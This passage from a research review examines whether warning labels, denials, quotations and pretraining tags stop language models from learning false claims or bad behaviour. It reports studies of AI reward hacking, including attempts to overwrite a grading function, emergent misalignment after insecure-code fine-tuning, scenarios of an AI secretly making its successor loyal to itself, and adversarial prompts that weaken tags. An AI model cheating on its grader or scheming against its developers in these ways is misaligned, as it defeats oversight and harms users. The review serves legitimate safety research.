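Penman removed or simplified parts of Goggles to find out which were necessary. Limiting the correction to one learned direction per matrix worked well in the long tests but reduced resistance to 26% for the novelists. Training Goggles only on 20-step runs led to a collapse in longer ones. For this version, the table reports 32% resistance on Sheeran and the appendix reports 15%, but both show that the model's general abilities were severely damaged, with its TruthfulQA score falling to 12%. Three other changes made Goggles'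 training diverge: averaging the inputs over all tokens, leaving out the adapter's current output, and replacing the network's nonlinear parts with a linear map. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence made little difference to most results.

Goggles produces unusually large updates. Penman measured each adapter's largest singular value, the maximum factor by which it can stretch an input, and found an average of 43, compared with 3.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. About 99% of the adapter's strength lay in one direction. But capping the value at 3.35 still left resistance at 98% for Sheeran and 78% for the dentist, so the method does not depend on such large updates.

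These results have several limitations. Penman tested only one model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, and changed only its adapters. The margins of error come from shuffling the documents for a single trained copy of Goggles, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if Penman trained it again. Qwen3-8B itself judged the answers on the short tests, and GPT-5.5 judged the long ones.

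The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, also matters. Penman reports that the frame does not work at rates lower than the one used to train Goggles. The short tests used that same rate, but the long tests used a tenth of it and the frame still worked. Perhaps the total amount of training matters more than the rate alone.

Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model with Goggles can evidently store a claim along with the information that it is fictional, and use both when it answers a plain question. Lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain why labels fail. But the developer chose which documents to pass through Goggles, so this isn't evidence that a model can recognize from the text that a claim is fictional.

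### Denials inside the sentence

Labels like those that Penman and Slocum and colleagues tested leave the false sentences intact, so a document can begin with a warning and still state several times that Ed Sheeran won the race. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the race", might work better, since the model would no longer be trained to predict the bare claim. No independent study appears to have compared the two approaches on the same claims.

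*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports the nearest test in a footnote. The researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, using either "is" or "is not". When asked who a made-up name referred to, the model named the famous person more readily after training on "is" than on "is not". The "is" statements had no such advantage on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived.

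This evidence is mixed. The denial affected answers to the question closest to the training text, but the model didn't apply the difference to related facts. The evidence also comes from a brief report of one experiment, and the statements were bare definitions without the supporting detail that makes synthetic documents effective.

In an informal test by LessWrong user gabeorosan, flatly stating that a document was false did little to reduce a model's belief in its claim, while attributing the document to a known fiction writer or quoting an expert who denied the claim reduced belief considerably. A commenter objected that an experiment with a single claim could not show whether the model had learned to heed denials or had simply learned to disbelieve that claim. gabeorosan agreed that the result was largely due to differences in phrasing and to disbelief in the specific claim. The test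 may justify a larger experiment, but it shouldn't carry much weight until someone runs one.

### Teaching a model what a label implies

A model can learn to discount labelled statements if the label helps it predict other training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this in their main experiment by fine-tuning Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. They replaced the names in facts about famous people with random strings. A definition then linked each string to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings.

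In the first stage, the model also trained on questions and answers about the people. The answers agreed with definitions that had the first tag. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described "xyz" as a queen. Definitions with the other tag were contradicted by the answers. A model could therefore learn that one tag marked reliable statements and the other marked unreliable ones.

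The second stage introduced new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags had no prior meaning, this difference must have come from the first stage. It disappeared when the researchers made the tags uninformative. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them more than on whether a definition agreed with the answers it had seen.

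The effect was small, and the model only partly separated reliable statements from unreliable ones. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on names with a contradictory definition than on names with no definition, so it had absorbed some of the unreliable statements even though its own training data contradicted them. The researchers also could not explain why the model did better on direct questions about identity when definitions had a new tag than when they had the reliable one.

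A disclaimer on a synthetic document lacks this kind of support. The model learned what "false" means during pretraining, but nothing else in the fine-tuning data contradicts the claim or rewards the model for rejecting it.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned four small open models to reject or correct false claims. They took 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had examined, and paired each with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so about one training example in 20 concerned a falsehood.

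The models rejected an average of 45.8% of 200 false claims before training and 76.0% afterwards, though none of these claims were in the training data. Their average score on TruthfulQA also rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. In another experiment, Raza and colleagues trained a model only on health claims. It rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political claims, so at least some of what it learned seems to apply to other subjects.

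These figures measure improvement over the original models, not over models fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. A model could also get a high rejection score by rejecting true claims along with false ones. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their method might cause models to refuse legitimate questions, but leave that problem for later work.

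Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that exposure to labelled falsehoods always makes a model believe them. The main difference from the disclaimer experiments is that Raza and colleagues' pairs train the model to respond to the claim with a correction, whereas documents with disclaimers train it to write page after page asserting the claim.

### Pretraining

Both Slocum et al. and Penman trained only adapters on models that had already finished pretraining. No independent study appears to have tested their kind of warning label during pretraining or while training all of a large language model's weights. Penman lists both settings as open questions for Goggles too.

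An older experiment covers a small part of this gap. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that early language models such as BERT, which predicts hidden words in a sentence, often filled in "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with the same word, "fly". This was possibly because negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones in ordinary text, so Kassner and Schütze trained BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of both.

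The language had 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites. If a subject was good, the sentences "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true. For 70% of the subjects, the training data included both kinds of sentence. For the others, it included only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and BERT had to predict the missing kind.

BERT correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had trained on, whether they were positive or negative, so it could learn that a claim was denied when the data also stated the truth. Its accuracy on the sentences left out of training was 20%. Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned the model to classify sentences as true or false, and it classified all the new ones correctly. As with Raza and colleagues' corrections, explicit training on the distinction worked after exposure to the text had not.

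The experiment doesn't settle whether a denial can teach the claim it denies. After reading only that a subject is not bad, BERT usually failed to conclude that the subject was good, but the accuracy score doesn't measure how often it answered "bad". The model was also small, with a tiny vocabulary, and much larger models might generalise differently.

Evidence from real training data is more encouraging, but only correlational. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined medical claims that lack scientific support and counted how many documents in models' training data promoted them. When asked directly about the evidence, four instruction-tuned models denied the false claims in 85% of their responses and supported them in 10%. For two of the models, OLMo and Alpaca, the tendency to produce such claims was more closely related to the share of documents that supported a claim than to the number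 that did.

If models learned a claim as well from refutations as from endorsements, adding refutations should not make them less likely to repeat it. The share of documents supporting a claim matters, which suggests that documents mentioning the claim without supporting it reduce its influence. But other differences between the claims could produce the same pattern, and some of the documents counted had nothing to do with the claim. Real refutations also do more than a warning label, because they usually explain what is true instead.

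## Does text that depicts or discusses bad behaviour teach a model to behave that way?

Text that depicts or discusses bad behaviour can teach a model to behave that way, but most of the evidence covers two special cases. The larger effects come from fine-tuning examples in which the assistant misbehaves, but most of the damage is prevented when the user's request gives an innocent reason for the behaviour. Documents that describe AI systems cheating or scheming usually have smaller effects, and later training removes many of those effects. Researchers know much less about the most common kinds of mention, such as a murderer's speech in a novel or an insult quoted in a newspaper.

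Training data can describe bad behaviour, as when a news article reports that a chatbot sabotaged a program, or demonstrate it, as when the assistant's own reply contains the sabotaged program. Somebody could label a description false, as with the claims about Ed Sheeran or cake temperatures. But a demonstration usually makes no such claim, so a model can learn why the assistant acted as it did only from the surrounding text.

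### Insecure code with and without a reason

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for Python programs (dataset size from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The assistant's code contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. After fine-tuning, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example is known as emergent misalignment.

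*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the behaviour in 20% of GPT-4o's answers, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. So the behaviour already depended partly on whether the prompt resembled the setting in which the model had learned it.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code and gave various legitimate reasons, such as needing examples for a secure programming course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment.

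Since the insecure replies were the same in both versions, the difference must have come from the requests. Learning to write flawed code is therefore not enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the classroom request explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant means harm. An unrequested, undisclosed flaw suggests a careless or malicious programmer, but a helpful programmer would write the same flaw for a teacher who asked for it.

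The classroom version is somewhat like quotation, because a lecturer who puts a flawed program on a slide is showing it without recommending it. But the assistant in these examples is also doing what the user wants. The result suggests that the purpose of an act affects what a model learns from it. It is weaker evidence that quotation marks or a disapproving narrator would have the same effect.

Emergent misalignment also doesn't require harmful examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Simple imitation can't explain why a model trained on such answers would behave maliciously. One proposed explanation is that the model learns what kind of speaker would give them.

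### What the classroom request leaves behind

Models trained on the version with the classroom request still learned to write insecure code. When Tan and colleagues tested them on coding prompts from outside the training data, they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original version. If endorsing something means doing it by default, these models seem to have endorsed writing insecure code without adopting the wider malice.

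The classroom models also gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" and asked the usual questions about unrelated subjects. They had given none with the default prompt, and the original model gave none with the added sentence. The sentence doesn't ask for bad behaviour, so the classroom models weren't simply following an instruction.

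Dubiński and colleagues measured this effect more carefully in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. They trained seven copies on the classroom dataset and asked each one eight open-ended questions, 100 times per question. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers discarded any that were incoherent or contained code. Almost none of the answers to the plain questions were misaligned. The share rose to 7.1% when the researchers placed each question inside a request for class materials that said the answer would contain no deliberate errors and was for legitimate purposes only. Seven copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of prompt.

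The misaligned answers were concentrated on a few questions. In a follow-up with three copies of the model, 8.0% of all answers with the class prompt were misaligned, compared with 30.4% for a question about gender roles and 14.4% for one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. One misaligned answer was that women belong in the kitchen.

After training on the classroom dataset, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the class prompt and 0.4% with a template that resembled a web-programming task. Betley and colleagues' finding therefore holds up well for GPT-4o, but it's not clear why GPT-4.1 was more affected.

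The follow-up also showed that the result depended on which model wrote the insecure code. The replies in the original dataset came from Claude, Anthropic's model. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own insecure replies to the classroom requests, kept the ones that contained real vulnerabilities, and trained GPT-4.1 on those. After this training, the class prompt no longer brought out misalignment. GPT-4.1 would already have given these replies a fairly high probability after a classroom request, so training on them probably changed the model less than training on Claude's did.

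When GPT-4.1 was trained on Claude's replies, the classroom request therefore worked partly by confining the misbehaviour to prompts about classes. A developer who tested the model with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Documents about reward hacking

Hu and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested the effect of text that discusses reward hacking, or cheating on the scoring method, without demonstrating it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of such documents. In one set, Claude is driven to maximise reward and often cheats. In the other, Claude tries to do what the user intended and never cheats. Both sets used words related to reward hacking and machine learning about equally often.

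Hu and colleagues then trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, making three passes over the documents. The set in which Claude cheats was larger, at about 150 million tokens compared with 92 million. The difference in size probably mattered little, because most of the change in behaviour happened within the first 59 million tokens of training.

The main test used tasks that slightly tempted a model to cheat. In one, the user asks for a highly persuasive review of a phone. The model first writes notes in a scratchpad that the prompt describes as hidden from oversight, then writes the review. One classifier checks whether the review exaggerates the phone's features or plays down reported faults, and another checks the notes for reasoning about how to maximise reward. The table gives the results for XL, the largest model in an internal series, and for a separate model from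 Anthropic's Haiku line.

| Model and measure | Before training | After "Claude cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Both sets discussed the same topic at length, but one increased reward hacking and the other reduced it. What the documents claimed about Claude must therefore have mattered, not the topic alone. A document can apparently mention cheating many times and still make a model cheat less, as long as it describes a Claude that doesn't cheat. This is more encouraging than the results for warning labels, but these documents described good behaviour in detail, which a bare warning label doesn't do.

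The XL model also reasoned about reward more after training on documents in which Claude never cheats. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents state that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. If so, the model learned the motive in these documents as well as the conduct, even though the motive was there only to explain the conduct.

The effects were modest, with decreases of about one percentage point, and not entirely consistent. Model L did not cheat more after training on the documents in which Claude cheats, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why. Model S did not cheat less after training on the other set, though 10% to 15% of its responses were off-topic even before training. Some criteria for cheating, such as whether a description used overly complex language, were also loose enough that an honest response could meet them.

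More serious cheating was very rare. In one test, Haiku models solved programming problems after a short round of reinforcement learning (training on rewards) that taught them only how to format their answers. They could see that their code was able to overwrite the function that graded it. The model trained on documents in which Claude cheats tried to overwrite the function 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the untreated model and 0.01% for the model trained on the other set. Only the model trained on the cheating documents succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

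Hu and colleagues also applied training closer to what a commercial model receives. This brought attempts to overwrite the grading function back to zero or nearly zero. It also removed the increase in deceptive behaviour, except that one version of the training left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Some smaller effects remained on reward hacking and on political sycophancy, where a model shifts its answers towards the user's politics.

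A further experiment suggests that descriptions of bad behaviour can have effects that ordinary tests miss. The researchers started with models that reasoned very little about reward after being fine-tuned to be helpful, and trained them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those that had earlier trained on documents in which Claude cheats reasoned about reward substantially more often.

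These percentages are not reliable estimates for ordinary training data, because Hu and colleagues used tens of millions of tokens on a single subject, which they describe as a key limitation. The documents also presented the cheating as fact, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would learn less from documents that presented it as fiction or refuted it.

### Pretraining on text about AI systems

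Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked a similar question about pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied what the text said about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. A second trained on the same kind of text after a blocklist removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Two more models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

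To test the models, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions that each offer an AI two courses of action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make the new system follow its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and other online material, and the researchers generated synthetic documents about situations similar to those in them. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

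| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they mention the bad behaviour while presenting good behaviour as the AI's choice. The model trained on them did much better than the one that had seen almost no discussion of AI, so for this kind of text, including the bad behaviour and its rejection worked better than leaving the subject out.

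The documents about misaligned AI had much less effect. They raised the misaligned share by six percentage points, to 51%, on the article questions and didn't change it on the textbook questions. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so 51% doesn't suggest a strong preference for misbehaviour. The six-point gap is also fairly weak evidence, because Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, since each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Their error bars cover variation in prompt wording but not variation between training runs.

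The improvement from removing text about AI is larger but harder to interpret. The blocklist removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as hostile discussion, and fiction as well as journalism and research. The synthetic documents also mixed research papers, news, science fiction and film summaries. The main comparison therefore can't show whether a story about a treacherous computer teaches a model less than a factual report does.

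It's also unclear what the test measures in a model that has only been pretrained. Such a model continues text, so if its training data depicted many treacherous AI systems, it might choose the treacherous option because it predicts that an AI in that scenario would. That could reflect knowledge of how people write about AI more than a disposition to act that way. The results after post-training, when the model has learned to answer as an assistant, are better evidence of endorsement.

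Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The benefit of pretraining on documents about aligned AI persisted afterwards. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on those documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

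The increase in misalignment from the bad examples did not persist through post-training. Afterwards, the model that had trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, when they added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misalignment persisted through post-training.

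These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures inclinations, not whether a model would carry out a harmful plan. They also report that pretraining on good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment. A model can evidently give good answers about how an AI should behave and still behave badly after fine-tuning on bad examples.

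### Quotations from questionable characters

Hu and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both used text about AI, which has an obvious connection to how an AI assistant behaves that a human villain's speech lacks. The most relevant evidence about villains' speeches comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who looked for changes inside GPT-4o after fine-tuning had made it misaligned.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active features. It approximates an activation $x$ as

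$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. For any given text, nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on some of its pretraining data and obtained about 2.1 million features.

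They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then measured which features had become more active on 44 test prompts, and selected 1,000 candidates. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations as the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

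A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Wang and colleagues kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

Wang and colleagues called the most powerful of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. A persona is a character or type of speaker that a model can represent and write as. In pretraining text, the feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's activity also increased more in every misaligned model they compared than in any of the aligned ones.

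Eight of the other nine features relate, at least loosely, to sarcasm, satire or fiction. One is most active on sarcastic remarks in reported speech, and another on sarcastic lines from fictional characters. In much of this writing, the author presents words without sincerely asserting them. The features that make GPT-4o misbehave are therefore largely ones it also uses to process mentioned speech.

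This shows that GPT-4o represents the speech of bad characters in a form that can drive its own answers as well as help it understand novels. Fine-tuning on bad advice presumably strengthens the toxic persona feature because the feature makes bad advice easier to predict, and the model then takes on the rest of the character's behaviour too.

However, a model can store depictions of bad behaviour without endorsing them. GPT-4o already had these features before the harmful fine-tuning and did not behave like a villain by default. Safety training could be the reason, but Wang and colleagues also examined a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment because of problems in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, and showed no general malice. This version had still been trained as a helpful assistant, so we can't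 tell how much of its good behaviour came from that training and how much from distinguishing a character's views from its own.

The experiment also doesn't show that quotations created the toxic persona feature. The passages that activate a feature most aren't necessarily the ones the model learned it from. Wang and colleagues found these passages in a public collection of web text, not in the data they used to train the autoencoder. Sincere abuse on internet forums may have contributed as much as dialogue in novels. To find out, someone would have to remove one kind of text, train a new model and look for the feature again.

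Recognising that text is unserious doesn't seem to stop a model from learning bad behaviour from it either. Wang and colleagues wrote two kinds of bad advice for each subject. One was subtly wrong. The other was often cartoonishly wrong, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, and a human reader might take it as a joke. Models trained on the cartoonish advice showed more activity in the feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more satirical or absurd answers, but they also became broadly misaligned, only slightly less than the models trained on subtle errors. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, which treated absurd answers as incoherent.

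The toxic persona feature can become more active before the model's behaviour changes. When 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, it was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. A model that passes a behavioural test may therefore already have moved some way towards misalignment.

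A single villainous character probably doesn't fully explain these results. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. The characters consistently scored low on care and fairness, even when they scored at the top of the scale for loyalty, authority or purity. None gave the same pattern of answers as models fine-tuned on insecure code. Eight characters are a small sample, but this suggests that fine-tuning on insecure code does something other than make the model play a typical villain.

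No study appears to have directly tested whether quotation marks or attribution to a speaker reduce how much harmful behaviour a model learns in training. The classroom dataset comes closest, because it keeps the harmful text the same and changes the context, but that context is a request rather than a quotation. gabeorosan's informal test attributed a document to a fiction writer, but it measured belief in one factual claim rather than behaviour.

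For a direct test, researchers would need to train separate models on different versions of the same harmful speech: as the assistant's own reply, as bare text with no speaker, as a quotation from a named character, and as a quotation that the narrator condemns. They would then give each model ordinary requests that mention neither the character nor the story. Some runs would also have to start from a model with no assistant training. Otherwise, good behaviour after training on the quotations could come from the assistant training rather than the quotation marks.

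## Do tags and source labels in pretraining keep harmful text separate?

Tags can keep harmful text fairly separate if someone supplies the right tag when using the model. There is much less evidence about what a model does without a tag, and a hostile prompt can weaken a tag's effect. These findings come from conditional pretraining, in which each text carries a tag for its quality, source or harmfulness. The written warnings that failed to stop models from learning false claims appeared only in small fine-tuning datasets, whereas a pretraining tag can appear on a large share of all the text a model reads. The model therefore has far more opportunity to learn what kind of writing goes with the tag.

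### Good tags and bad tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of discouraging a model from imitating the worst of its pretraining data. Conditional training did best overall. For toxic language, it works as follows:

1. Software splits every document into sentences, and a classifier estimates how likely each sentence is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.
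2. The software puts a "good" tag in front of each sentence that the classifier considers acceptable and a "bad" tag in front of the rest.
3. The model trains on all of the text with the ordinary loss, which also covers the tags.
4. When the model is in use, the developer starts the prompt with the good tag, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed this tag in training.

Conditional training keeps documents that filtering would discard based on the same scores, so a model can still use an abusive forum post to learn facts, vocabulary and what abuse looks like.

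Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 3.3 billion tokens. They sampled 4,096 short passages from each model and scored them for toxicity. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The same classifier had tagged the training data and scored these passages, so the test would miss any kind of abuse that the classifier tends to overlook.

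Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted content in all three tasks, which also covered personal information and badly formatted code. On the personal information and code tasks, however, it moved the model's predictions further from those of a much larger model than any other method did, which suggests a greater loss of general ability.

The researchers also tried starting with ordinary pretraining and adding tags later, which helped less than using tags from the start. For personal information, the score for unwanted content was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth.

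All the scores for conditional training come from text the model wrote after a good tag. They show that the model can avoid writing abuse when given that tag, but endorsement depends on what a model does by default. A developer can make the tag part of the default by adding it to every prompt, which may be enough in practice, but anybody with a copy of the weights could leave it out.

### Why hostile prompts weaken a tag

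Pretraining data comes from many sources, and a model that predicts it well has to work out what kind of source it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe this with a mixture formula:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s)\; p(s \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $s$ is a source. Each source has its own probability for the next token, and the formula weights that probability by how likely the text so far is to have come from that source. Whoever writes the prompt therefore affects the weights. In Castillo and colleagues' example, the sources are Wikipedia and Reddit, and a few Reddit-style sentences could put the model into a "Reddit mode".

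Suppose the two sources are an abusive forum and an encyclopedia, and a harmful continuation has a probability of 0.30 on the forum and 0.01 in the encyclopedia. If the model gives the forum a 10% chance of being the source, the total probability of the harmful continuation is

$$0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.01 = 0.039$$

Now suppose the prompt opens with an insult, which raises the forum's share to 80%. The total becomes

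$$0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.01 = 0.242$$

By Bayes' rule, an opening has this effect if it is 36 times as likely to appear on the forum as in the encyclopedia, as many insults would be. If a good tag appears only on encyclopedia text, it identifies the source, so the probability stays at 0.01 however the prompt opens.

Real tags are less reliable, because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose 1% of the text with a good tag actually came from the forum. After a neutral opening, the harmful continuation has a probability of about 0.013, so the mistakes hardly matter. After the insult, the chance that the text came from the forum rises to about 27%, and the probability of the harmful continuation rises to about 0.087. So a slightly unreliable tag can work well in ordinary use but still fail fairly often under attack.

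Korbak and colleagues found something similar when they attacked their own models. They had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, write prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Over ten rounds, they gave it the more successful prompts as examples and had it write more. The model with conditional training remained up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity kept rising, with no clear sign of levelling off. Tagging errors may not be the only reason, because a good tag followed by a hostile prompt is rare in training, and a real model may handle that combination worse than the formula implies.

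### A channel the text cannot write to

In Korbak and colleagues' method, the tag is one more token in the prompt, so the text after it can act as evidence against it. Castillo and colleagues tried to prevent this with Mancelle-3B, a model of about 3 billion parameters that receives its conditions separately from the prompt. An encoder network processes a list of features that the next passage should or should not have. The network that writes the text can use the encoder's output but sends nothing back to the encoder, so nothing in the prompt can change that output.

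The features come from a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that OpenAI researchers used to find the toxic persona feature. Castillo and colleagues grouped about 7,200 features of another model into 844 units, each with a description in plain English. During training, the channel gave the model a description of each passage before the model predicted it. Because this description contained information that the preceding text did not, using it lowered the loss. The researchers also spliced documents together so that the preceding text would be less useful for predicting what came next.

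To test the model, the researchers set the channel to make a chosen concept appear in its answers, then added a suffix to the user's request meant to remove the concept. In one attack, a language model repeatedly proposed new suffixes and kept those that worked. In the other, they trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained Pythia, an older open model of similar size, to follow the same kind of steering when it appeared in the prompt.

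| How the model received the concept | Concept score kept after suffix search | Concepts broken by trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel, set from example texts | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Separate channel, set from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Instruction in the prompt, Pythia | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| List of features in the prompt, Pythia | 73% | 11 of 33 |

The best Pythia version and Mancelle-3B performed almost equally under the suffix search but very differently under the trained attacker. Models with no special training in steering did far worse. When the concept was given in an ordinary instruction, Qwen2.5-3B kept 26% of its score after the suffix search and SmolLM3-3B kept 19%.

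These models differ in much more than the channel, so a smaller experiment is better evidence. Castillo and colleagues compared a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle with a conventional model of nearly the same size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks, the version with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, while the conventional model scored at most 0.83.

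The design makes a condition harder to override, but Castillo and colleagues did not test whether it keeps harmful text separate. The protection also requires someone to set the channel. If nobody does, Mancelle-3B predicts the features of the next passage from the text so far. This reintroduces the term $p(s \mid x_{<t})$, so whoever wrote the prompt can influence those features again. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, but they expect the attacker would need access to the model's internals.

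The computation needed for labelling is another obstacle. The researchers trained on the same text for nearly ten passes, so labelling took only 5% to 10% of their computing budget. They estimate that without this repetition, labelling would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

### Web addresses as tags

A web page's address already labels its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also learn to work without them. They call this method "metadata conditioning then cooldown", or MeCo. They excluded the address from the loss, as Slocum and colleagues did with the tags they put on synthetic documents.

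A 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks when tested without addresses. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. MeCo needed its final phase without addresses, since a model that had addresses throughout pretraining averaged 50.3% when tested without them. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, but when they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run on different data, the average score varied by only about 0.1 percentage points.

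Gao and colleagues then measured toxicity the same way Korbak and colleagues did. Starting the text with en.wikipedia.org reduced toxicity in both the ordinary model and the MeCo model, but more in the MeCo model. The MeCo model with the address was several times less toxic than the ordinary model without it. Some of this improvement doesn't require tags in pretraining, presumably because an ordinary model also learns what kind of writing goes with Wikipedia's address. The test used no hostile prompts, and they did not study how MeCo interacts with post-training, so it's unclear how well the separation would hold up in a finished assistant.

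Addresses also affected how well the model answered factual questions. On a set of common-sense questions with no worked examples, the MeCo model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. With no address, it scored 54.7%, much closer to its 4chan score. A model's untagged output may therefore understate what it knows.

The addresses helped in training even when they had no meaning. When Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, the average benchmark score was still 56.7%. The benefit in training apparently comes from marking which documents belong together. An address's meaning can still matter when the model is in use, where made-up addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com raised the average to 57.2%. The model had no documents from these sites to learn from, so it must have been responding to the words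 in their names.

### When the model has to infer the source

If a tag always identifies the source of a text, the model may be less likely to learn to recognise the source from the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using an artificial language where they knew the source of every sentence.

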